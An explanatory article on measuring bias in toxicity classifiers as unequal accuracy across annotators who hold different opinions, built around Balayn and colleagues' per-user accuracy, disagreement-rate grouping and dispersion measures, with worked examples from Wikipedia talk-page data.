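# Measuring bias in classifiers as unequal performance across users who hold different opinions

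## How classifiers learn from people who disagree

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and online forums use them to flag comments that may drive readers away. Developers usually judge a classifier by how often its output is correct, which works well when everyone would accept the same answer. But two careful readers may disagree about whether a comment is insulting, and any single output will then suit only one of them. Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon (2019), in *Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning*, called a classifier unfair when it performs unequally across the people who use it. To measure that inequality, they needed each person's individual label, which developers usually discard after combining it with the others.

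### From labels to a classifier

A modern classifier learns to recognise toxic comments from labelled examples, not from rules written by hand. Developers collect the examples, pay people called annotators to label them, and run a training procedure that finds a pattern linking the examples to the labels. Each label is called an annotation. Many annotators work through crowdsourcing platforms, which split a large job into small paid tasks and offer them to anyone who signs up.

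Logistic regression, the method that Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, used to predict toxicity, shows the procedure in a simple form. The program turns each comment into a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, one for each word in the vocabulary. A number is large when the word is frequent in that comment and rare elsewhere. The program multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

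score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The classifier outputs "toxic" when the score is above some threshold, commonly 0.5. Training adjusts the weights until the scores on the training examples are as close as possible to their labels, with 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. A word that appears mainly in comments labeled "toxic" gets a positive weight. Large neural networks replace the weighted sum with a much longer calculation, but training can also adjust their weights to fit labels.

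A classifier can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers test it on examples kept out of training. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia. They split their annotations at random in the ratio 3:1:1 for training, tuning the classifier's settings, and testing. Annotators' labels therefore serve for both training and testing. Balayn and colleagues (2019) pointed out that if the labels lean towards one view, a classifier that leans the same way will pass the test, and its developers may never notice.

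The importance of disagreement between annotators depends on the task. Recognising a handwritten digit is an objective task, since an annotator who reads a clear 7 as a 4 has made a mistake. Rating the beauty of a photograph, the violence of a film scene or the toxicity of a comment is a subjective task, because careful annotators can give different labels without any of them being mistaken.

### Several labels, one answer

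Annotators make mistakes, and a few click at random to finish sooner. The usual remedy is to collect several labels for each item and keep the most common one, the majority vote. When an item has a correct answer, adding annotators makes the majority vote more reliable. For example, if each annotator labels an item correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the majority of three annotators is correct with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and the majority of five with probability about 0.94.

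The calculation assumes that there is a correct answer. If 60% of readers find a comment toxic and 40% do not, adding annotators makes "toxic" more certain to win the vote but does not resolve the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found this pattern in judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, a task that seems less subjective than judging toxicity. Disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it.

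Machine-learning researchers call the labels they assume to be correct the "ground truth", but in many datasets the labels are less certain than that term implies. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish a "gold label", which often comes from an expert, from a "silver label", such as a majority vote used when nobody has established the true label. They add that agreement does not prove a label right, because annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way. Gold labels are hardly available for toxicity, since it is unclear who would count as an expert on what offends people.

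A developer can also train a classifier on how annotators split. Wulczyn and colleagues argued that for personal attacks there may be "no single true class", and they trained one version of each classifier on the majority vote and another on the share of annotators on each side. In the second version, a comment that seven of ten annotators considered an attack entered training as 0.7 rather than 1. For their best classifier, training on shares raised the rank correlation between its scores and the share of annotators who saw an attack from about 0.59 to 0.68. It also made the classifier slightly better at predicting the majority vote. The chance that a comment with an "attack" majority scored higher than one without rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. Taking the majority vote therefore discards information that is useful even for predicting the majority. However, a share of 0.7 doesn't show who the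 other three annotators were, and a classifier that outputs it cannot match its answer to a particular reader.

Majority voting is still standard practice. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and criticises the field for treating disagreement as noise to remove. It also describes how annotators increasingly check labels suggested by a model instead of writing their own. This may hide disagreement before any vote, because annotators are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to dispute it.

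### Accuracy and error rates

Once every test item has one label treated as correct, scoring a classifier only requires counting its right and wrong answers. Suppose a forum tests a classifier on 1,000 comments, of which 100 have the correct label "toxic".

| | Output: toxic | Output: non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label: toxic | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct label: non-toxic | 30 | 870 | 900 |

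Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, here (60 + 870) / 1,000 = 93%. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that it flags, 60 / 100 = 60%. The true negative rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it correctly labels non-toxic, 870 / 900 = 96.7%. The classifier misses the remaining 40% of toxic comments (the false negative rate) and wrongly flags the remaining 3.3% of non-toxic comments (the false positive rate).

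Accuracy alone can mislead when one category is rare. In the example, a program that labeled every comment "non-toxic" would be 90% accurate but miss every toxic comment. The imbalance can be even greater in real data. Wulczyn and colleagues found that a majority of annotators saw a personal attack in only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments, so a program that never reported an attack would have been 99.1% accurate.

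### The Wikipedia toxicity data

Balayn and her co-authors ran their experiments on a companion dataset that covers toxicity in general, not only personal attacks. It consists of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss the articles they are working on. Annotators on the platform CrowdFlower rated each comment on a five-point scale from −2 (very toxic) through 0 (neither) to 2 (very healthy). The scale defines a very toxic comment as one that is "very likely to make you leave a discussion" and a very healthy comment as one that is likely to make you want to continue. Because these definitions refer to the reader's own reaction, two people can give the same comment opposite ratings and both be accurate.

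Published descriptions differ on the size of the dataset. In their 2018 workshop paper, Balayn and colleagues count 159,686 comments, with about ten labels each, and 4,301 annotators. A later paper from the same line of work, *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019), gives 100,000 comments and 3,500 annotators. The smaller figures are probably rounded. The dataset's page, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, lists "over 100k" comments, and the master's thesis behind these papers, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models* (Balayn, 2018), reports background information for only 3,591 of the 4,301 annotators.

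The dataset is unusual because it records the annotators' age group, gender, education and first language. It does not record ethnicity, which psychologists also link to how people perceive offensive speech. The annotators are far from representative of the public, as 1,862 of them were between 18 and 30 years old and only 30 were over 60.

Balayn and her co-authors reduce the five ratings to two categories by counting −2 and −1 as toxic and everything else as non-toxic, and then take the majority vote. Other researchers have used different rules on the same comments. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) treats a comment as toxic if more than two annotators rated it toxic or very toxic and they outnumber those who rated it healthy or very healthy. Neutral ratings don't count under this rule. The table applies both rules to three comments from the dataset, each with ten labels.

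| Comment | Toxic or very toxic | Neither | Healthy or very healthy | Majority vote | Rule in *Towards non-toxic landscapes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking." | 5 | 3 | 2 | tie | toxic |
| "Everywhere, you were also very disruptive as well." | 3 | 5 | 2 | non-toxic | toxic |
| Thanks to an editor for protecting pages from "gutless vandals" | 4 | 2 | 4 | non-toxic | non-toxic |

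The remark about disruption is non-toxic under one rule and toxic under the other, although the annotations are the same. The tie also needs a rule, and Balayn labels ties as toxic. Annotators can also split for reasons other than opinion. They saw each comment without the conversation around it, and Balayn attributes the disagreement over the first two comments to that missing context. The instructions also didn't cover comments like the one about "gutless vandals", which is kind to one person and rude about others. Six of ten annotators found a complaint that someone "told me to stick my head in a bucket of lava" toxic, and Balayn attributes that split mainly to the annotators' own perception.

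It is hard to establish how common such splits are. In their 2019 paper, Balayn and colleagues report that 61% of the samples drew disagreement even on the binary scale. The thesis reports around 60,000 comments without full agreement, about 38% of 159,686, so the two figures cannot both describe the whole dataset. The 61% may be the share of unanimous comments reported by mistake, since that share is roughly 62% by the thesis's count, or it may describe a subset. Most splits are lopsided. On average, about 92% of a comment's binary labels match the majority, and *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) did not use the dataset, partly because most of its comments show so little disagreement. Annotators agree less on comments that the majority labels toxic than on the rest, and those are the comments a moderator would have to act on.

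Later toxicity datasets also show plenty of disagreement. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Excluding errors and answers that were compatible with each other, most disagreements arose because annotators read a comment in different ways and accepted each other's readings as valid.

Many developers never see how annotators disagreed. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a copy of the Wikipedia data that labels each comment 0 or 1 for toxicity, based on the majority vote of its annotators. Anyone who trains a classifier on that copy can't tell whether any annotators disagreed with the label, or which ones.

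### Protected attributes and group fairness

Researchers studied unfair classifiers well before they studied differences of opinion, and they were mostly concerned with discrimination. They typically looked at classifiers that sort people, such as one that predicts whether someone convicted of a crime will reoffend. The law commonly prohibits discrimination based on traits such as sex, age or ethnicity, which are called protected attributes. Group fairness requires a classifier to treat groups equally if they differ only in a protected attribute, and researchers have turned this requirement into several numerical criteria.

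Equal accuracy means that the classifier is correct equally often for every group. Equal error rates means that every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The second criterion can reveal differences that the first misses. For example, a classifier could be 90% accurate for both men and women, but make only false positives about men and only false negatives about women. It would satisfy equal accuracy even though only men would risk being wrongly flagged.

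Both criteria take the correct label as given. That is reasonable enough when the label records whether someone committed a crime, which does not depend on who is asked. But whether a comment is labeled toxic depends on who the annotators are, because the label is whichever answer most of them gave. If six of ten annotators find a comment toxic, a classifier that outputs "toxic" is correct according to the test set but wrong according to the other four. If different people dissent each time, everyone occasionally gets an output they disagree with. But if the same people are repeatedly outvoted, the classifier will keep failing them, and its overall accuracy will not show it.

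## Bias defined as unequal performance across users

To find out whether a classifier is repeatedly wrong for the same users, a tester has to measure its accuracy against each user's own labels instead of pooling everyone's labels. The tester can then compare accuracy across users.

### The definition

Let f be a classifier, x an item such as a comment, and y_u(x) the label that user u gave to x. The per-user accuracy of f for u is

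A_u(f) = (number of items u labelled on which f(x) = y_u(x)) / (number of items u labelled)

The classifier is biased to the extent that A_u(f) varies across users. If A_u(f) is the same for everyone, the classifier is unbiased in this sense.

Suppose three readers label the same five comments, and a classifier always outputs their majority vote.

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Classifier's output |
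|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | non-toxic | toxic |
| 2 | toxic | non-toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 3 | non-toxic | non-toxic | toxic | non-toxic |
| 4 | non-toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic | non-toxic |
| 5 | toxic | toxic | non-toxic | toxic |
| Per-user accuracy | 100% | 80% | 40% | |

This classifier would get a perfect score if tested against the majority vote, even though it is wrong more than half the time for Chloe and never for Ana.

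In their July 2018 workshop paper, Balayn and colleagues argued that a fairer algorithm should give different outputs for the same comment depending on who reads it, but they did not yet define fairness. In her thesis that September, Balayn defined an algorithm as fair when its prediction performance is "equal for each user". She used "performance" to mean how well the outputs match people's labels, not speed or memory use. In 2019, Balayn and colleagues described the problem as an "inequality of inclusion of the opinions of the users" in a system's outputs. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* keeps the idea but replaces "unfair" with "biased", calling a system biased "when its performance is unequal across its end-users". None of these works requires accuracy as the measure of performance, so a developer who cares more about missed insults than about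 wrongly flagged jokes could compare true positive rates instead.

Users of a real forum rarely label what they read, so y_u(x) is usually known only for annotators. Balayn and colleagues therefore use the annotators in place of the users and do not address how the two populations differ. If few annotators share an opinion that is common among a forum's readers, the measure will barely reflect how badly the classifier serves those readers. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* recommends recruiting annotators who resemble the eventual users, but acknowledges that they are hard to identify, recruit and retain.

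### Judging items instead of people

A classifier that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend classifies people. A toxicity classifier classifies comments, and its users are the people who receive the results. Because of this difference, Balayn concluded that she could not simply reuse the existing definitions of bias.

Under this definition, a classifier can be unfair to an individual user as well as to a group. A forum reader encounters the classifier's output thousands of times and so has their own error rate, whereas a defendant typically receives a single prediction, so only groups of defendants have error rates. The definition therefore doesn't require sorting people into groups, although researchers still group users when they calculate bias.

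A credit classifier could also, in principle, be right about everyone, whereas a toxicity classifier that gives all readers the same output cannot be right for every reader, because readers disagree about what is toxic.

Balayn also argued that unequal performance between demographic groups would do less direct harm here than in lending or sentencing, because the classifier does not decide how to treat a person. This is plausible for readers of a comment but less so for its writer, since a moderator may delete it.

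### The author, the group and the reader

A toxicity classifier can wrong at least three parties, and researchers have used the word "bias" for all three cases.

When a classifier mistakes a way of writing for hostility, it harms the people who write that way. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. All of the classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in tweets written in African American English than in tweets written in Standard American English. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the problem persists in a widely used open model, which scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) points out that dialect bias causes speech by Black authors to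 be suppressed more often than speech by others.

When a classifier reacts to the name of a group mentioned in a comment, it harms that group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) defines this bias as a skew in the scores caused by identity-related content in the text. It can arise when a word such as "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, so the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that neutral statements containing identity terms were among those that the services, especially Google's and Microsoft's, most often flagged by mistake.

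Newer classifiers built on large language models may fail these groups in a different way. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one such model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. However, 8 of the 13 statements it wrongly flagged about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. Once the researchers controlled for wording, differences in false positives shrank towards zero, but differences in false negatives remained. The more persistent problem with these models seems to be that they miss hatred against some groups more often than against others.

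Per-user accuracy measures only the harm to the reader, which occurs when the classifier hides a comment they would have accepted or shows them one they find toxic.

These wrongs often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If every annotator misreads a friendly greeting in African American English as an insult, a classifier that flags the greeting agrees with all of them, so it lowers nobody's per-user accuracy even though it silences the author. The example is plausible, because in an experiment by Sap and colleagues, described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Conversely, a classifier could treat every dialect and every group alike and still match the same readers' labels whenever readers disagree.

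"Annotator bias" differs from unequal performance across users because it is a property of the labels and exists before anyone trains a classifier. In a later study by Sap and colleagues, also described by Sabadin and colleagues, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in language attacking Black people and more in African American English. Calling this a bias means judging the labels against an outside standard, whereas per-user accuracy treats each label as correct for the person who gave it. Correcting annotator bias can therefore conflict with equalizing accuracy across users. If a developer discounts the labels of racist annotators, the classifier will probably become less accurate for those annotators, and the measured bias across users may then increase.

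### Where the inequality comes from

Balayn and colleagues traced the inequality to three parts of the development process: the data, the model and the evaluation.

Developers remove minority opinions from the data when they combine annotators' labels. Balayn and colleagues (2018) contrasted this "majority-bias" with the identity-term bias that other researchers had already found in the same Wikipedia comments. Identity-term bias came from an imbalance in the content of the comments rather than from how researchers processed the labels. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) suggests that a language model used in place of the annotators can have the same bias as they do when combined, because it is itself a kind of aggregate of the many people whose writing it learned from.

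Some evidence suggests that combining labels harms dissenters. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) compared accuracy for annotators whose labels were least similar to the majority vote with accuracy for the rest. The gap was wider for a conventional classifier than for two models that learn from each annotator's labels. The paper concludes that combining labels causes the unfairness. But the conventional classifier also gave everyone the same output, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the wider gap came from combining labels.

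Most classifiers receive only the item as input, with no information about the user, so they give every user the same output. Suppose seven of ten annotators find a comment toxic and the developer keeps all ten labels. The training data then contain the comment ten times, seven with the label 1 and three with the label 0. The score that best fits these examples is 0.7, which is above the usual threshold, so the classifier outputs "toxic" for everyone, as it would if trained on the majority vote. The experiments in the 2018 paper fit this reasoning, since a classifier trained on majority votes matched 70% of individual labels and one trained on the individual labels matched 71%.

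The proposed remedy is to give the model two inputs, the item and the user, so that the output can differ from one person to the next. For example, a filter could hide a comment from a child but show it to an adult who doesn't find it toxic. Such a model also has to be trained on individual labels, because majority votes give every user the same label for the same comment and leave the classifier no differences between users to learn. Even with individual labels, the inequality may persist. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to predict individual annotators generally do better on those who tend to agree with others.

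The usual evaluation, which tests a classifier against majority votes, then hides the effects of the data and the model. The classifier matched 76% of majority votes but only 70% of individual labels, so a developer who relied on the usual test would overestimate how well it served people.

Other researchers have since begun to test classifiers against individual labels. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method called disagreement deconvolution, which recalculates standard measures such as accuracy by comparing a classifier's output with each annotator's stable opinion. The Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which research teams compete on the same datasets, now takes a similar approach. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), one of its scores is the share of annotators whose label a system gets wrong, averaged over all items.

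These scores reflect disagreement more accurately, but an average still cannot show whose labels the system gets wrong. Suppose ten annotators label every item and a system mispredicts exactly one annotator's label each time. If the errors are spread evenly across the annotators, the system is 90% accurate for everyone. If they always fall on the same person, it is 100% accurate for nine people and 0% accurate for the tenth. Average accuracy is 90% in both cases.

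Balayn ran into this limitation in her thesis. She tested four versions of a toxicity classifier that she expected to differ in fairness, because some had information about the annotators and others did not. All four had accuracies on individual labels between 68.8% and 69.0%. She took this as a sign that standard measures hide unfairness, although the figures could equally mean that the four versions behaved almost identically. The 2019 paper offers better evidence, because Balayn and colleagues grouped annotators by how often they disagreed with the majority and found two classifiers with the same average performance, 0.68, but with dispersions of 0.07 and 0.04.

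### Why the measure needs two numbers

Even if averages are misleading, it would be a mistake to report only the inequality, because equality does not imply accuracy. A classifier that matches every label of every user is 100% accurate for each of them, and so perfectly equal. But as Balayn notes, a classifier that performs very badly is also completely fair by her definition if it performs equally badly for everyone.

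Labeling each comment by coin toss would remove the inequality in the long run, because the coin would match any person's opinions about half the time and everyone's accuracy would approach 50%. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, average accuracy would fall from 73% to 50%. Chloe would gain ten percentage points, while Ben would lose thirty and Ana fifty.

A program that never flags anything also performs equally across users, and it is no more useful. Its true positive rate is 0% and its true negative rate is 100% for everyone.

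For this reason, *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* reports both how much performance varies across users and how good it is on average. A classifier that is more equal and more accurate than another is better by this measure. If it is more equal but less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more equal performance, because the definition doesn't specify this.

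### Fairness evaluation in 2026

Researchers have many more ways to model disagreement than in 2018, but their fairness evaluations have developed less. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) surveyed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and concluded that most fairness evaluations are "descriptive rather than normative". A typical evaluation shows that a model performs worse for one group than another, without specifying what result would count as fair. Balayn's definition does specify equal performance as the fair result, but it sets no limit on how much inequality is acceptable.

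Xu and Jurgens propose using three criteria from research on classifiers that judge people, all of which must be adapted: statistical parity, equalized opportunity and subgroup fairness.

Statistical parity usually means that every group receives the favourable output equally often. A single-output classifier automatically meets this requirement for forum readers who see the same comments, because it flags the same ones for everyone, however much readers disagree with the flags. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* uses the term for comparing accuracy between groups of annotators, which is much closer to Balayn's definition than to the usual meaning.

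Equalized opportunity transfers more easily. It requires equal true positive rates, so the classifier should catch the same share of the comments that each group of readers finds toxic. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) used a criterion of this kind in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*. They built a classifier that takes into account both the annotator's racial group and the group that a comment targets, and measured the largest difference in true positive rate between any two groups. The difference was 0.17 for their classifier, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for two earlier designs. Even with their classifier, the share of toxic comments caught ranged from 70% for Black people to 53% for Asian people.

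When combining annotators' perspectives, Gupta and colleagues gave weight only to annotators from the group that the comment targeted. Their result is therefore as much about the targeted group as about the reader, and it can't show how well the classifier serves other readers. But the weighting is at least an explicit decision about whose judgement should count, and a forum with different priorities could choose other weights.

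Subgroup fairness applies a criterion to many overlapping groups at once, so that good results for women and for young people cannot hide bad results for young women. When users differ in opinion, it is hard to decide which groups to check, because people who judge comments alike may share no demographic trait.

Xu and Jurgens also suggest testing whether a model preserves the pattern of disagreement between people. If two annotators usually agree with each other and disagree with a third, the model's predictions for the three should show the same pattern. A single-output classifier cannot pass this test, because it makes the same prediction for everyone. The survey links this proposal to epistemic justice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker for the fair treatment of people as sources of knowledge. On that view, a classifier could wrong a dissenting reader by treating their judgement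 as an error, even if showing or hiding the comments did no harm.

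## How the measure is computed

Testers need a summary because they can't compare a classifier's accuracy for thousands of annotators one by one. In their 2018 workshop paper, Balayn and colleagues reported accuracy separately for annotators who rarely and often disagreed with the majority, but gave no overall score for inequality. Balayn added one in her thesis two months later, and the two 2019 papers use simpler versions of it. The thesis and both papers reduce a classifier's results to the average and the dispersion of its performance across groups of users.

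### From individual labels to two numbers

The calculation begins without the classifier. For each annotator u, the tester counts the labels that differ from the majority vote and divides by the number of labels u gave. This is the average disagreement rate (ADR):

ADR_u = (number of items u labelled on which y_u(x) ≠ m(x)) / (number of items u labelled)

Here m(x) is the majority vote on item x. An annotator who dissents on 4 of 20 comments has an ADR of 0.20.

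In the version that Balayn and colleagues published in 2019, the tester then sorts the annotators into groups by ADR, computes each person's per-user accuracy and averages it within each group. Let S_i be the average for group i, S̄ the mean of these averages and G the number of groups. The classifier's general performance is S̄, and its inequality is the standard deviation across groups:

dispersion = √[ ((S₁ − S̄)² + … + (S_G − S̄)²) / (G − 1) ]

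Suppose six annotators each label 20 comments, and the tester divides them into three groups.

| Annotator | Labels that differ from the majority vote | ADR | Outputs that match the annotator's label | Per-user accuracy | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.00 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 3 | 0.15 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| D | 3 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
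| E | 6 | 0.30 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| F | 8 | 0.40 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

If a classifier's accuracy is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 for three groups of users, the mean is 0.77. The three accuracies are 0.13 above, 0.03 above and 0.17 below the mean, which gives a dispersion of 0.15. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.60 for all three groups would have a dispersion of 0, even though it would be less accurate for two groups and no more accurate for the third.

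Bias is defined in terms of individual users, so Balayn first plotted the classifiers' accuracy for each user. Accuracy was very high or very low for many users, but the plots looked much alike for two classifiers that she expected to differ, and they did not show why accuracy was low for some users. She therefore grouped users by ADR, which links low accuracy to a possible cause, that the classifier follows the majority.

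However, the group averages hide any inequality within a group. Suppose two annotators both have an ADR of 0.30, the first because they find more comments toxic than most people do and the second because they find fewer toxic. A classifier that flags comments readily might match 90% of the first annotator's labels and 50% of the second's. Their average would be 70%, which wouldn't show the difference. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for clusters of annotators who label alike.

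Each group also counts equally, however many people it contains. If the three groups in the example stood for 900, 90 and 10 users, the average user would get an accuracy of 0.89, but the reported mean would still be 0.77. Balayn wanted the score to depend as little as possible on who was in the test set, and equal weights prevent good results for a large majority who mostly agree from hiding poor results for everyone else. However, equal weights also let a few people strongly affect the score. After Balayn removed annotators who seemed to answer at random, only about 4.5% of those remaining disagreed with the majority more than 20% of the time. Her full calculation covers ADRs up to 0.39, so if ten groups divide that range evenly, about half of the groups together represent fewer than 5% of the annotators.

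ADR is a crude measure of dissent because it doesn't account for how close each vote was. An annotator on the losing side of a 6–4 split is counted the same as a lone dissenter among ten. In a 5–5 split, which Balayn counts as toxic, everyone who chose "non-toxic" counts as a dissenter. Lowmanstone and colleagues use a finer score, the share of the other annotators who gave the item a different label. In a 6–4 split, this is 6/9 = 0.67 for someone on the losing side and 4/9 = 0.44 for someone on the winning side. For a lone dissenter it is 1. The score also leaves out the annotator's own vote, which helps decide the majority when there are only ten labels.

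### A classifier that returns the majority vote

Consider a classifier that always outputs the majority vote, so that f(x) = m(x). It is wrong for user u on exactly those items where u dissents. Therefore

A_u(f) = 1 − ADR_u

If a classifier gets a perfect score on the usual test, a user who dissents on 4 of 20 comments gets an accuracy of 80%. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the ADRs were 0, 0.20 and 0.60, and the accuracies were 100%, 80% and 40%. The accuracy of such a classifier therefore differs between users by exactly as much as their rates of dissent differ.

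The identity also explains why the range of ADRs in the test set matters so much. Suppose each group spans ten percentage points of ADR, and the average ADR of its members is the midpoint of that range. The same majority-vote classifier then gets different results depending on which annotators the test includes.

| Highest ADR in the test | Group accuracies | Mean | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
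| 0.30 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.95, 0.85, … 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.95, 0.85, … 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The classifier treats every individual the same way in all three rows. Only the presence of stronger dissenters changes the score.

Balayn and colleagues required their measure to be independent of the evaluation dataset, but it is independent only when the datasets contain comparable groups. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* acknowledges that the range can have a large effect, and recommends either reporting it or computing the score for several ranges. It also recommends publishing each group's result and size, which would let readers see whether a low dispersion reflects equal treatment or a shortage of dissenters.

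Most classifiers only approximate the majority vote. Suppose a classifier matches it on a share a of the comments, and its mistakes are no more or less common where user u dissents. With two categories, a dissenter is right about the output whenever the classifier gets the majority wrong, so

A_u(f) = a(1 − ADR_u) + (1 − a)ADR_u = a − (2a − 1)ADR_u

When a = 1, the classifier's accuracy is ten points lower for a user whose ADR is ten points higher. The difference is 5.2 points when a = 0.76, the share of majority votes that the classifier matched in the 2018 experiments, and zero when a = 0.5. A classifier's accuracy can therefore become more equal across users simply because it gets worse at predicting the majority vote. The effect is probably stronger in practice, since classifiers tend to err on disputed comments, where dissenters are more common.

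### Scoring toxic and non-toxic comments separately

The thesis contains a more elaborate version of the measure. For each user, Balayn computes the true positive rate and the true negative rate, with the user's own labels as the standard. She averages each rate within the ADR groups, calculates its mean and standard deviation across groups, and then averages the two categories:

dispersion = (dispersion for toxic + dispersion for non-toxic) / 2

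general performance = (mean for toxic + mean for non-toxic) / 2

The measure keeps the categories separate so that good results on one can't hide poor results on the other. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.60 for one group, and rates of 0.40 and 1.00 for another. Both groups average 0.70, so the classifier appears to treat them equally. But people in the second group still see most of the comments they find toxic, while people in the first lose many comments they would have accepted. The thesis version gives a dispersion of 0.28 for each category, and so 0.28 overall.

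Balayn also considered taking one standard deviation across all the rates, but that can be above zero even when a classifier treats users equally. If a classifier catches 60% of toxic comments and correctly passes 90% of non-toxic comments for every user, the pooled standard deviation would still be about 0.15. She gave the categories equal weight so that the many non-toxic comments in the data would not dominate.

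Averaging dilutes an inequality that affects only one category. Balayn compared six ADR groups, after merging everyone with an ADR above 0.5 because there were too few of them to compare separately. For the classifier trained on majority votes, true positive rates differed significantly in 9 of the 15 pairs of groups, while true negative rates differed significantly in none. The combined score therefore probably understates the inequality in how well the classifier catches comments that users find toxic.

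Balayn chose the other settings mainly for stability. She tried between 1 and 13 groups. A single group always gives a dispersion of 0, because there is nothing to compare it with. With about ten groups, results changed little when she varied the number of groups or the range of ADRs. She preferred the standard deviation to the difference between the highest and lowest group averages, because that difference depends on only two groups, so one group with too few labels for a reliable average could determine the result. For general performance, she preferred the mean to the lowest group average, which tends to fall as the number of groups rises.

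These statistical reasons are reasonable, but they do not establish that the standard deviation best reflects what users lose. An extreme group average may be due to chance in a small sample, or it may come from a group that the measure is meant to identify.

The method also works with other measures of performance. Xu and Jurgens list several that researchers now compute for each annotator, including the average size of the error when labels are numbers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* divides the distance between the predicted and actual rating by the range of the scale, so a prediction one step off on the five-point toxicity scale would count as an error of 0.25. A tester could average these errors within ADR groups without first reducing the ratings to "toxic" and "non-toxic".

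### The test on two toxicity classifiers

In 2019, Balayn and colleagues applied the measure to two logistic regression classifiers. They trained one on comments with majority-vote labels and the other on individual annotators' labels, with each annotator's age, gender and education as additional inputs. They evaluated both on balanced data, using accuracy as the performance metric.

| Classifier | Mean accuracy across ADR groups | Dispersion |
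|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Trained on individual labels and demographics | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The classifier trained on majority votes did worst for the annotators who dissented most. The classifier given demographic information did better for them but did not close the gap, and *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* reports that its performance was more unequal between demographic groups. The mean stayed at 0.68, so unless rounding hides a difference, gains for some ADR groups must have come with losses for others. Because the mean weights small and large groups equally, more people may have lost accuracy than gained it.

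The test does not show which change reduced the dispersion, because the classifiers differed in both their training labels and their inputs. A table in the thesis gives some evidence by comparing four versions of the classifier on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic labels. It reports the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic according to the label. One version encodes each demographic trait as a single number, and another uses a separate yes-or-no input for every age band, gender and level of education.

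| Training data | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy on toxic labels | Accuracy on non-toxic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 0.664 | 0.689 | 0.616 | 0.761 |
| Individual labels | 0.666 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.760 |
| Individual labels, demographics as numbers | 0.674 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.739 |
| Individual labels, demographics as yes-or-no inputs | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.639 | 0.740 |

The thesis gives 0.690 as the last figure in the third row, but this must be a mistake. With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic labels, the other figures in the row imply 0.739.

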